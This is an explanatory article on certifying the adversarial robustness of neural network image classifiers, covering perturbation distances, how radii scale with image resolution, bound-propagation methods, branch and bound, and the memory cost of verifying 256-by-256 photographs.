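# Certifying neural network robustness on high-resolution images

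## What a robustness certificate claims about an image

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on labelled examples. For many of them, an attacker can compute a change to the picture that is too small for a person to notice but still changes the label. A classifier is robust at a picture if no change of a stated kind and size alters the label. A robustness certificate is a proof that the classifier is robust at that picture.

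The weakness first drew attention as a security problem. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace its study to two groups that worked independently. One, which included their co-author Battista Biggio, showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks by adding a computed disturbance to the input. The other, around Christian Szegedy, found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and named the disturbed inputs adversarial examples. The disturbances, called adversarial perturbations, take fairly little computation to find, but small ones rarely occur by chance, so a classifier can do well on ordinary test photographs, and even on noisy ones, and still be fragile.

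### From pixels to a margin

A neural network might classify face photographs by whether the person is wearing glasses. It receives each photograph as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel, usually scaled from 0 to 1. The list passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, using weights fixed by training, and applies a simple function to each sum. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, x), so it outputs 0 for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes it as a switch that is off for negative inputs and on for positive ones. The last layer outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

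The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. If "glasses" scores 2.1 and "no glasses" scores 0.4, the margin is 1.7. Changing the photograph shifts both scores, and the answer changes when the score for "no glasses" exceeds the score for "glasses".

Write F(x) for the class that the network predicts on image x. A certificate at x with radius ε is a proof of the following statement:

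F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε.

The images x′ that the statement covers make up the perturbation set. There are far too many of them to try one by one, so verification works with the scores. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, put the task as a minimisation. Let y be the predicted class and j any other class. Find the smallest value that the difference

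score of y on x′ − score of j on x′

takes anywhere in the perturbation set. If this minimum is above zero for every j, no image in the set changes the answer. The glasses classifier has only two classes, so there is one minimum to bound.

The statement is incomplete until someone says how to measure distance. Two measures dominate the literature. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance carried over to many dimensions. They can differ a great deal. Changing one pixel value by 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 on both measures. Changing every value in a 256-by-256 colour photograph by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.01 and an ℓ2 distance of about 4.4, because the photograph has 196,608 values and the square root of that number is about 443. (The right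 radius at a given resolution is a problem of its own.)

For a classifier without ReLU units, the minimum has an exact formula. Suppose the score difference is a weighted sum of three pixel values, with weights 2, −1 and 2, and equals 0.9 on some picture. Under ℓ∞, the worst perturbation moves each value by ε in the harmful direction and lowers the difference by (2 + 1 + 2)ε = 5ε, so the answer cannot change when ε is below 0.18. Under ℓ2, the largest possible fall is ε times the length of the weight vector, √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so the answer cannot change when ε is below 0.3. The same picture and classifier have two different radii, so a radius is meaningful only if its distance is named.

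A network with ReLU units lacks this convenience. If a unit can switch between off and on inside the perturbation set, the network computes a different weighted sum on each side of the switch. A proof has to hold for every combination of on and off units that occurs in the set.

### Why passing an attack proves nothing

The usual way to test robustness is with an attack, a program that searches the perturbation set for an image that changes the network's answer. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that most increases the network's error and moves it back into the set whenever it leaves. AutoAttack combines several attacks and needs no manual tuning. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust over the set, since anyone can run the network on the image it found and see the label change. If the attack fails, the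 set may still contain such an image that the search missed.

Undefended networks do very badly in these tests. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained a standard 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes. It correctly classified 92.95% of unaltered test images but only 0.28% under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Spread evenly over the image, a change of that size moves each colour value by a little over 2 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

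The same experiment included a network trained on images altered by PGD attacks, a method known as adversarial training. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.88%, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell by about six points. This is a large improvement, but it was measured only against AutoAttack. According to Brau and colleagues, defences without a proof have tended to hold against the attacks of their day and then weaken when someone builds a stronger attack or tunes an old one better. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, reports that running a verifier on an adversarially trained network fails to produce a proof in a reasonable time, despite years of progress in the algorithms.

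So robustness and certifiability are separate properties. The linear classifier above is trivial to certify, but if its margins are small, the certified radii will be tiny. An adversarially trained network may be hard to fool even if nobody can prove it.

The quantity one would like to know is the true robust accuracy: the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that no perturbation in the set can flip. Attacks overestimate it, because they miss some harmful images. Certificates underestimate it, because some robust images resist proof. At any one radius, then,

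certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) show in *Cascading Robustness Verification* how wide this bracket can be. They tested a small network with 500 hidden units, trained on MNIST handwritten digits, against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1. A fast verifier based on linear programming certified 42% of the images. A slower one based on semidefinite programming, a tighter approximation, certified 88% but needed more than five hours per image on a six-core processor. PGD succeeded on 10%, so robust accuracy is at most 90%. With only the fast verifier, one could have concluded only that robust accuracy was between 42% and 90%. Both verifiers were run on the same network, so the 46-point difference between them reflects only how loose the fast one was.

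On a second network of the same design, trained with linear-programming bounds, the fast verifier certified 82% of the images and the slow one 88%, while the attack succeeded on 12%. The slow verifier's lower bound on robust accuracy equals the attack's upper bound, so true robust accuracy on those images is 88%. I would not expect the bounds to match often outside small networks.

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack bracket the true robust accuracy only if both are measured with the same distance and radius, which is not always the case in published tables. One of the networks of Chiron and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 62.12% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, and an accuracy of 51.80% under an attack with a budget of 0.5. The certified figure can be the higher one because the two tests use different radii, each customary for its kind of test.

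### What a verifier's answer means

A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, an image and a radius, and tries to prove that no change to the image within that radius can change the network's answer. Verifiers differ in what a user can conclude when the proof fails.

A complete verifier either proves the image robust or produces a counterexample, an image inside the perturbation set with a different label. An incomplete verifier replaces the network's exact behaviour with a simpler over-estimate of what its scores could do. If no other class can win even under the over-estimate, the certificate is sound. If another class can win, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be vulnerable or the over-estimate may be too loose. In the MNIST experiment, the images that made up the gap between 42% and 88% were all robust, but the looser method could not certify them.

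A complete verifier is guaranteed to prove or disprove a property only if it has unlimited time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules of the annual competition for these tools, in which each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and answering "unknown" or running out of time earns nothing. The developers of one entrant, PyRAT, describe it as complete for ReLU networks "given enough time". A large network may take too long to verify in practice, and *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) still lists deep networks and high-dimensional images as the main limitation of complete verifiers.

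Certificates also differ in certainty. A deterministic certificate always holds. A probabilistic one comes from a procedure that draws random samples and has a small chance, fixed in advance, of certifying an image that is not robust. Li and colleagues give 99.9% as a typical confidence level. The remaining 0.1% is the chance of an error caused by unlucky sampling, not the share of perturbations that will succeed. The main method of this type, randomised smoothing, classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the image, and its certificate applies to the whole voting procedure, not to the network alone.

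Either way, the proof shows only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network misclassifies a photograph, a certificate guarantees that it gives every nearby photograph the same wrong label. Once the glasses classifier is in use, new photographs arrive without labels. The owner can compute a certificate for each one, but the only evidence that certified answers are correct is the classifier's certified accuracy on a labelled test set.

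There is also a gap between the mathematics and the program that carries it out. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) showed that earlier certification programs could, in certain circumstances, certify outputs that were not robust, and that an adversary could exploit this. This was partly because the programs relied on numerical approximations that do not guarantee a valid bound. The competition rules reflect a similar concern, deducting 150 points for a wrong answer and awarding 10 for a right one.

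### The size of a photograph

A classifier's input dimension is the number of values it reads, which is the image's height times its width times the number of colour channels. Researchers compute most certificates on datasets whose images are small by this measure.

| Images | Height × width × channels | Input dimension | Relative to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 28 × 28 × 1 | 784 | about 1/4 |
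| CIFAR-10 (photographs, ten classes) | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (reduced photographs) | 64 × 64 × 3 | 12,288 | 4 |
| ImageNet at its usual crop | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 49 |
| Colour photograph, 256 by 256 | 256 × 256 × 3 | 196,608 | 64 |

In the survey by Li and colleagues, complete verifiers reach only MNIST or CIFAR-10, and incomplete methods without smoothing reach at most Tiny-ImageNet. Every method that reaches ImageNet uses smoothing, and almost all of these give probabilistic certificates. The survey is some years old, but the jump in its table from 12,288 input dimensions for Tiny-ImageNet to 150,528 for ImageNet is still a useful check on claims that a method "scales".

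The glasses classifier in the last row, which has 64 times the input of a CIFAR-10 network, is a realistic case for which data exist. The CelebA collection labels celebrity faces with 40 attributes. Its high-quality version, CelebA-HQ, holds 30,000 faces at 1024 by 1024 pixels, which researchers commonly shrink to 256 by 256, as *An Acceleration Framework for High Resolution Image Synthesis* (2019) does. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) verified a network of this type at a lower resolution, using a detector for the 40 attributes on 64-by-64 faces, one sixteenth of the input. Yuan, Wang and Su wrote in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) that CelebA-HQ images at 256 by 256 had "exceeded" the capacity of the certification frameworks of the time. They still used the dataset to show finer changes to a face than small images allow.

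An owner who wants a certificate for the glasses classifier first has to choose a distance and a radius, bearing in mind that the familiar values come from much smaller images. Before spending money on computing time, the owner can estimate whether any verifier can handle the network as it stands. If none can, the owner can train a new network designed so that the proof takes little computation, or keep the existing network, take a vote among its predictions on noisy copies of each photograph, and accept a probabilistic certificate.

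None of this covers a turned head, different lighting or a smile, which change many pixels by large amounts and need a different kind of perturbation set. A printed sticker over part of the face also needs a different kind. To outline the glasses as well as detect them, the system has to label every pixel, so a certificate must cover many answers at once. An owner who buys a classifier instead of building one has to work out from the seller's published figures exactly what the seller has proved. In every case, the owner must decide whether the radius and certified accuracy achievable at 196,608 inputs are good enough for the intended use.

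## Setting the perturbation size when resolution changes

Certificates on CIFAR-10 customarily use an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 distance adds up squared changes over every value in the image, so a fixed radius allows a smaller average change per value as the number of values grows. If the owner of the glasses classifier used 36/255 on 256-by-256 photographs, the radius would be too small by a factor of eight for comparing certified accuracies with those on CIFAR-10.

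### The resampling rule

Take a small image and a perturbed copy of it, and enlarge both s times per side by replacing each pixel with an s-by-s block of identical pixels. The two pictures look exactly as they did before. But each squared change now appears s² times in the sum, so the sum grows by a factor of s² and its square root by a factor of s. The largest single change stays the same. Hence:

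ℓ2 distance after enlarging = s × ℓ2 distance before

ℓ∞ distance after enlarging = ℓ∞ distance before

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, reach the same scaling by fixing the typical change per input value. The total size of the perturbation then grows as √d under ℓ2, where d is the input dimension, and stays constant under ℓ∞. They also give a perceptual argument for this scaling. Because the statistics of natural images hardly depend on resolution, the ℓ2 length of an image grows as √d, so a radius that grows at the same rate keeps the ratio of image size to perturbation size constant. They concede that the eye is sensitive to how fine a pattern is as well, and they claim the scaling holds only to an order of magnitude.

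Dividing each ℓ2 radius by √d, where d is the number of values in the image, makes radii comparable across resolutions. The result is the root-mean-square change per value, which is easier to picture in grey levels, the 255 steps of an ordinary image file.

| Image side (three colours) | Input dimension | Root-mean-square change at ℓ2 radius 36/255, in grey levels | ℓ2 radius as strong per pixel as 36/255 on CIFAR-10 |
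|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| 64 (Tiny-ImageNet) | 12,288 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 224 (ImageNet) | 150,528 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 256 (the glasses classifier) | 196,608 | 0.08 | 1.13 |
| 1024 (full-size CelebA-HQ) | 3,145,728 | 0.02 | 4.52 |

With an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, an attacker can change 36² = 1,296 values by one grey level each, whatever the size of the image. That is 42% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image and 0.7% of those in a 256-by-256 photograph.

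The customary radius on ImageNet is 1, and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports its headline ImageNet gain at that radius. Per pixel, this is almost identical to the customary 36/255 on CIFAR-10, because an ImageNet crop is 7 times as wide as a CIFAR-10 image and 7 × 36/255 is 0.99. A certificate at 36/255 on ImageNet is therefore seven times weaker per pixel than one at the same radius on CIFAR-10.

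Using the same radius at different resolutions can reverse a ranking of datasets. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports a best certified accuracy at radius 1.0 of 37% on ImageNet and 22% on CIFAR-10, which makes ImageNet look easier even though it has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. Per pixel, however, a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet corresponds to about 0.14 on CIFAR-10. The paper's table has no column for 0.14, but the best CIFAR-10 classifier reached 61% at 0.25, and certified accuracy can't rise as the radius grows. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 0.14 is therefore at least 61%, which is at least 24 points higher than on ImageNet at the same strength per pixel.

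The root-mean-square figure, ε/√d, is also a guaranteed ℓ∞ radius. If no value changes by more than ε/√d, the ℓ2 distance is at most ε, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius ε covers the change. For the glasses classifier, an ℓ2 radius of 1.13 covers every change of up to 0.65 grey levels per value. Covering every change of up to one level per value, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, would require an ℓ2 radius of 443/255, or about 1.74.

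All these conversions assume pixel values between 0 and 1. Many training programs divide pixel values by their standard deviation, and some papers report perturbation sizes in these rescaled units. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues do this for the perturbation sizes used in training, and tell readers to multiply by 0.2 to convert them to the 0-to-1 scale.

Two perturbation sets that allow the same change per pixel are not necessarily equivalent, because they can differ in effective input dimension, the number of values that can vary independently. Enlarged CIFAR-10 perturbations change all 64 pixels of an 8-by-8 block alike, so they have only 3,072 independent values, while the full set at 256 by 256 has 196,608. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) studies the effect of this dimension by restricting attacks on 224-by-224 images to subspaces of chosen dimension.

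The extra perturbations include fine textures that a small image cannot hold and changes to a few isolated pixels. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.13, an attacker can change one colour value from 0 to 1, whereas at 36/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, no value can change by more than 36 levels. Whether a single bright dot in a large photograph matters depends on the application, and its owner has to decide this before choosing ℓ2. An ℓ∞ radius rules out such dots at every resolution.

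### Shrinking the photograph first

The resampling rule also works in reverse, and this gives the owner a cheap way to certify large photographs. Suppose the system replaces every s-by-s block of pixels with its average and passes the small image to a small network. Let δ₁, δ₂ and so on be the s² changes in one block of one colour channel. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(sum of the δs)² ≤ s² × (sum of the squared δs).

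Dividing both sides by s⁴ turns the left side into the squared change of the block's average, and the right side into 1/s² times the block's summed squared changes. Adding up the blocks and taking the square root gives

ℓ2 change of the small image ≤ (1/s) × ℓ2 change of the original.

The two sides are equal when all the pixels in each block change by the same amount, so no smaller factor would be valid. Block averaging therefore has an ℓ2 operator norm of 1/s.

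Suppose a verifier proves that the small network's answer is constant within a radius r of the shrunken photograph. Any perturbation of the original photograph of size up to s × r moves the shrunken one by at most r, so the original has a certified radius of s × r. For example, shrinking from 256 to 32 pixels per side makes s equal to 8, so a certified radius of 36/255 for the small image becomes 1.13 for the large one. Under ℓ∞ the radius stays the same, because an average of changes that are each at most ε is also at most ε.

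The root-mean-square change is 0.65 grey levels both before and after, so the eightfold increase adds no strength. The owner does gain a much smaller problem for the verifier, with 3,072 inputs instead of 196,608.

The certificate covers the whole system, including the averaging, so it depends on the resizing code. Some libraries shrink an image by keeping one pixel in every block and discarding the others. This method has an ℓ2 factor of 1, because an attacker can put the entire change on the pixels that are kept, so the radius does not grow. Bicubic resizing gives some pixels negative weights, so it can enlarge an ℓ∞ change. Rounding the averages to whole grey levels can also enlarge a change. Two nearly equal averages can round to neighbouring levels, which adds almost a full level to the change in each value, more than the whole budget of 0.65. The system should therefore pass the averages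 to the network unrounded.

Shrinking an image loses detail. For example, suppose a pair of spectacles has a dark wire frame two pixels wide, with a brightness of 0.2 against skin at 0.7. In an 8-by-8 block that the wire crosses from top to bottom, it fills a quarter of the area, so the block's average is 0.575. The contrast between frame and skin drops from 0.5 to 0.125. Sunglasses would look almost the same after shrinking. Shrinking is generally suited to questions about large areas, such as hair colour or whether someone is wearing a hat, and poorly suited to thin frames, small earrings or printed text.

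The owner can find out how much resolution the glasses task needs by training networks at 32, 64 and 128 pixels per side and comparing their clean accuracy with the full-size network's. The smallest size with acceptable accuracy is the natural candidate. At 64 pixels the factor s is 4, so the small network must be certified to a radius of 0.28 to guarantee a radius of 1.13 on the original image.

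Some evidence suggests that fine detail helps a classifier to be both robust and accurate. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues built a 12-class dataset of about 80,000 ImageNet photographs at 256 by 256 pixels and adversarially trained networks on the originals and on shrunken versions. The full-size networks achieved much better combinations of accuracy and robustness. However, the researchers measured robustness using very weak attacks, with perturbations of 0.08% of the pixel range, or about a fifth of a grey level. They did not have to prove that the networks were robust, which is where smaller images have an advantage.

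### Whether larger images must be more vulnerable

Robustness at a matched radius might be impossible for large images, in which case no training method or verifier would help. Defences worked on MNIST but did far worse on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and some researchers suspected that high dimension itself was the cause.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem that seems to confirm the suspicion. They treat an image as a point in a cube with one axis per pixel value. In many dimensions, if a region fills at least half the cube, almost every point of the cube lies within a short distance of it. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube. The other classes then fill at least half, so most points of the cube are close to a different answer. Call an image safe if the classifier gets it right and no perturbation within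 ℓ2 distance ε changes the label. The theorem bounds the share of safe images in the class:

share of safe images ≤ U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

Here U is the highest density of the class relative to images spread evenly over the cube, so a class that is itself spread evenly has U = 1. For U = 1, the bound is 99.5% at the CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255, which is hardly a restriction, but only 0.005% at 1.13, the matched radius for 256-by-256 photographs. If faces were spread evenly over the cube, certifying the glasses classifier at that radius would be hopeless.

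U equals 1 only if every pixel value is independent of its neighbours, as in television static. In a photograph of a face, neighbouring pixels are nearly the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object to explanations that attribute vulnerability to the data for this reason. As resolution rises, pixels become more correlated and images concentrate in a smaller part of the cube, so extra resolution should, if anything, make classification easier.

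Even slight concentration makes the bound vacuous. If each value were confined to 99.99% of its range, the class would fill about three billionths of the cube, U would exceed 300 million, and the theorem would be consistent with every image being safe. Such images would not be safer, since one could repeat the argument inside the slightly smaller cube. The example shows only that we cannot use the formula to settle the question for real photographs without knowing U, which nobody knows.

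*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises a related objection. Most points in a class region may lie near its boundary while the natural images, a tiny fraction of those points, all lie far from it. In that case, the geometry would not explain why attacks on natural images succeed.

Shafahi and colleagues largely accept the point about correlation, although others often cite their paper to support the opposite view. They enlarged MNIST digits by repeating pixels and proved that the limits on robustness stay the same if the radius grows with the side of the image. The proof uses both halves of the resampling rule. A robust classifier for large digits can classify small ones if they are enlarged first, and one for small digits can classify large ones if blocks of pixels are averaged, so neither size can be fundamentally harder.

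Experiments by Shafahi and colleagues are consistent with this. Adversarially trained digit classifiers withstood perturbations that doubled in size each time the image's side length doubled, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels. The researchers also compared 56-by-56 digits, which have 3,136 inputs, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool, which they attribute to the greater complexity of the images.

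Even so, networks trained without adversarial training do become more vulnerable as images get larger, and the enlarged digits were far easier to attack than the originals. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain why using a single unit that takes all d pixel values as input. Its starting weights are normally random, with a typical size of 1/√d, which keeps its output from being huge or negligible. An ℓ∞ attacker who moves every value by ε in the harmful direction shifts the output by about d × ε × 1/√d = ε√d. (Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and shifts the output by only about ε.) Going from 32 to 256 pixels per side makes √d eight times larger, so the shift at a fixed ℓ∞ radius also grows eightfold. They prove the same growth for a wide class of ReLU networks with random starting weights, almost regardless of architecture.

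The proof does not cover trained networks, so they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, then trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy on unperturbed images was the same at every size, but vulnerability grew roughly as √d. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually eliminated it, with almost no loss of accuracy until the growth had nearly disappeared.

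The linear classifier with weights 2, −1 and 2 shows what a robust network has to learn. Its score difference of 0.9 gave an ℓ∞ radius of 0.18 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.3. If each pixel becomes a 2-by-2 block and each copy gets a quarter of the old weight, the score and the ℓ∞ radius stay the same, while the ℓ2 radius doubles to 0.6, as the resampling rule requires. Random starting weights only halve when the number of inputs quadruples, so their absolute values add up to twice as much, and ordinary training does not correct this.

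The discussion so far concerns one picture at several sizes. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, call this scenario artificial because people usually collect high-resolution images for tasks that small images cannot support. They certified CIFAR-10 by randomised smoothing at 8, 16 and 32 pixels per side, and the certified radii rose with resolution for a fixed amount of noise. With equal noise, however, the typical ℓ2 radius was not substantially larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. By the resampling rule, an equal ℓ2 radius on ImageNet corresponds to a per-pixel change only a seventh as large as on CIFAR-10.

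Whether the glasses classifier can be certified at a perturbation size of 1.13 may depend on the kind of glasses it has to detect. If it only has to detect sunglasses, a 256-by-256 photograph is close to an enlarged small one, and the theory doesn't rule out a certificate at that size. If it has to detect wire frames, it depends on detail a few pixels wide, and the argument from repeated pixels no longer applies.

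## Estimating whether a verifier can handle the network

Suppose the owner of the glasses classifier has chosen an ℓ∞ radius of one grey level, 1/255, and already has a network that was trained without certification in mind. The easiest way to get a certificate would be to run an existing verifier on it. Whether this works depends mainly on how many ReLU units can switch between off and on within the perturbation set, and on how much memory the bounds take up. The owner can estimate both before running the verifier.

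Most verifiers for image classifiers compute a lower bound on the smallest score difference in the perturbation set. If the bound is above zero, the verifier certifies the image. If not, it runs longer to try to raise the bound.

### Bounds on two hidden neurons

A network small enough to work by hand shows where bounds lose accuracy. Let a and b be the changes to two pixel values, measured in units of the radius, so that each lies between −1 and 1. Two hidden neurons compute

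z₁ = a + b + 1

z₂ = a + b

and ReLU turns these into h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂). The score for "glasses" minus the score for "no glasses" is

m = h₁ − h₂ + 0.25.

On the unaltered photograph, a and b are zero, so h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and m is 1.25. If a + b is positive, h₁ and h₂ rise together and m stays at 1.25. If a + b is negative, m falls until a + b reaches −1, then stays at 0.25. The smallest score difference is therefore 0.25, and the photograph is robust. Nobody can find the minimum by inspection like this in a network of realistic size.

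The simplest method, interval bound propagation, records only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Here z₁ runs from −1 to 3 and z₂ from −2 to 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 3 and h₂ between 0 and 2. The lowest m these intervals allow is 0 − 2 + 0.25 = −1.75, so the proof fails. This bound combines the lowest h₁, which requires a + b to be at most −1, with the highest h₂, which requires a + b to be 2. No photograph can meet both conditions, but the intervals don't record that the two neurons depend on the same pixels.

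Linear bound propagation keeps that information by bounding each neuron with a weighted sum of the pixel changes. ReLU gets in the way, because its graph bends at zero. A neuron whose input keeps the same sign throughout the perturbation set causes no trouble, since ReLU is then a straight line. Both neurons here are unstable: their inputs can be negative or positive. For an unstable neuron with input between l (below zero) and u (above zero), the line joining the two ends of the graph lies on or above it:

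ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the bent graph. Replacing the graph with these two lines is called a relaxation. The upper line is furthest from the graph at z = 0, where the gap is u|l|/(u + |l|). For z₂, this gap is 1, which is half the neuron's maximum output.

A lower bound on m needs the lower line for h₁ and the upper line for h₂, which gives

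m ≥ α(a + b + 1) − (a + b + 2)/2 + 0.25.

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of pixel changes, so its minimum has an exact formula. CROWN, a method from 2018, fixes the slope α beforehand, commonly at 1 if the neuron's range extends further above zero than below it and at 0 otherwise. Here α is 1 and the bound is −0.75. α-CROWN, from 2021, searches for the slope that gives the highest bound. At α = 1/2 the pixel changes cancel, leaving a bound of −0.25.

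| Method | Lower bound on m (true minimum 0.25) | Clean score difference needed for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −1.75 | above 3 |
| CROWN | −0.75 | above 2 |
| α-CROWN | −0.25 | above 1.5 |
| Exact minimum | 0.25 | above 1 |

The last column shows what would happen if the constant 0.25 were larger. Even a crude method can certify a photograph that the network classifies with a wide enough margin. This photograph's margin is 1.25, which is too small for even α-CROWN to certify it.

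### How errors build up over layers

In a deep network, a value like m feeds further neurons. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how α-CROWN works layer by layer. It finds limits on each neuron's input, uses them to draw the lines that replace ReLU, and substitutes backwards through the earlier layers until it reaches the pixels. Any slack in one layer's limits therefore affects the lines drawn in the next.

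Suppose m is the input of a ReLU unit in a second layer. Its true range is 0.25 to 1.25, so the unit is always on and needs no relaxation. Interval bounds give a range of −1.75 to 3.25, and the upper line of the resulting relaxation is as much as 1.1 above the ReLU's graph. α-CROWN gives a range of −0.25 to 1.75, and the largest gap is 0.2. Both methods wrongly treat the unit as unstable, and relaxing it adds new error to the error already in the bounds.

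Interval bounds can widen very quickly from layer to layer. Suppose each neuron in a convolutional layer reads a 3 by 3 window of the layer below, across 64 channels, which gives it 576 inputs. If its weights are all +1/24 or −1/24, random changes of size w in the inputs move the output by about w, but the interval bound must cover the worst case, which is 576 × w/24 = 24w. Over three such layers the bound grows by a factor of 13,824, before any reduction from units that are switched off. Interval bounds are usually useless on a deep network unless its training kept them small.

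### Splitting into cases

When the linear bounds are too loose, a complete verifier splits the problem into two cases, one with an unstable neuron off and one with it on. The neuron's activation function is linear in each case.

The proof splits the example into two cases by the sign of z₂. If z₂ is at most 0, then h₂ is 0, and since h₁ can't be negative, m is at least 0.25. If z₂ is at least 0, then a + b is also at least 0, so z₁ is at least 1 and both neurons are on. The pixel changes then cancel, and m is exactly 1.25. Since m is positive in both cases, the proof is complete.

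This procedure is called branch and bound. It computes a bound for each case, closes the cases whose bound is positive, and splits the rest again. With k unstable neurons there can be up to 2^k cases. The example had two unstable neurons but needed two cases instead of four, partly because fixing one neuron settled the other. Good verifiers depend on such reductions. With 60 unstable neurons, a program that checked a million cases a second would need more than 36,000 years to check all 2^60.

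The number of unstable neurons grows with resolution. A first-layer neuron is unstable if its input on the unaltered image is closer to zero than the perturbation radius ε times the sum of its absolute weights. For a neuron with 27 weights of size 0.1 and ε = 1/255, that threshold is about 0.011. If the neurons' inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, about 1% of the neurons are unstable. In a layer with 16 channels, that is about 170 neurons for a 32-by-32 image and 11,000 for a 256-by-256 image. Deeper layers have wider input ranges and usually a larger share of unstable neurons.

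Splitting pixel ranges instead of neurons works well for networks with a handful of inputs. It is infeasible for a photograph, because halving the range of every value just once would produce 2^196,608 boxes. The French verifier PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more unstable neurons. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the rewritten networks are harder to verify, although every photograph is exactly as robust as before. Two networks with the same accuracy and true robustness can therefore need very different amounts of computation to verify.

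### What the worst case implies

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but finding one, or proving that none exists, is as hard as a large family of other search problems. Every known algorithm that solves all instances of those problems has a worst-case running time that grows extremely fast with the size of the instance, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can avoid this.

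The theorem is about the hardest networks of each size, so it doesn't predict the running time for a particular photograph and network. The same research group tested its verifier on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems from this set with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Computers had become faster in the meantime, but the algorithms had also improved.

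Even problems taken from the theory are not always hard. Another benchmark encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas as ReLU networks with one hidden layer. 3-SAT is a logic problem that researchers commonly use in NP-completeness proofs. Four tools solved all 100 instances, but the formulas had at most 100 variables, so this doesn't show that larger ones are easy.

The owner also can't infer from this that ordinary image classifiers are easy to verify. The competition organisers give figures for six networks, all trained to make proofs easier, on 32-by-32 and 64-by-64 images. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. For one of the six networks, it ran out of time on 14% of the test images. α-CROWN without splitting avoids an exponential number of cases by returning an inconclusive answer when its bound is too low.

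### Memory at 256 by 256

In a network that reads CIFAR-10 images, a linear bound on one neuron has a weight for each of the 3,072 inputs. A layer with 16 channels of 32 by 32 neurons has 16,384 neurons, so its bounds need a matrix of 16,384 × 3,072 weights. At four bytes per weight, the matrix takes 0.2 GB, which fits easily in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip most verifiers run on.

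At 256 by 256, the same layer has 64 times as many neurons as at 32 by 32, and each neuron's bound has 64 times as many weights. The matrix therefore grows 4,096-fold, to about 825 GB. Lower and upper bounds each need a matrix, so a single layer needs about 1,650 GB for a single photograph. The larger of the two GPUs offered in the verification competition has 24 GB.

Storing this whole matrix would be wasteful because most of its entries are zero. A neuron in a first convolutional layer with 3-by-3 windows depends on only 27 pixel values. A neuron in the tenth such layer depends on a window of 21 by 21 pixels, or 1,323 values.

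| What the verifier stores for one layer | 32 by 32 | 256 by 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix of linear bounds | 0.2 GB | 825 GB |
| Non-zero weights only, first 3-by-3 layer | 1.8 MB | 113 MB |
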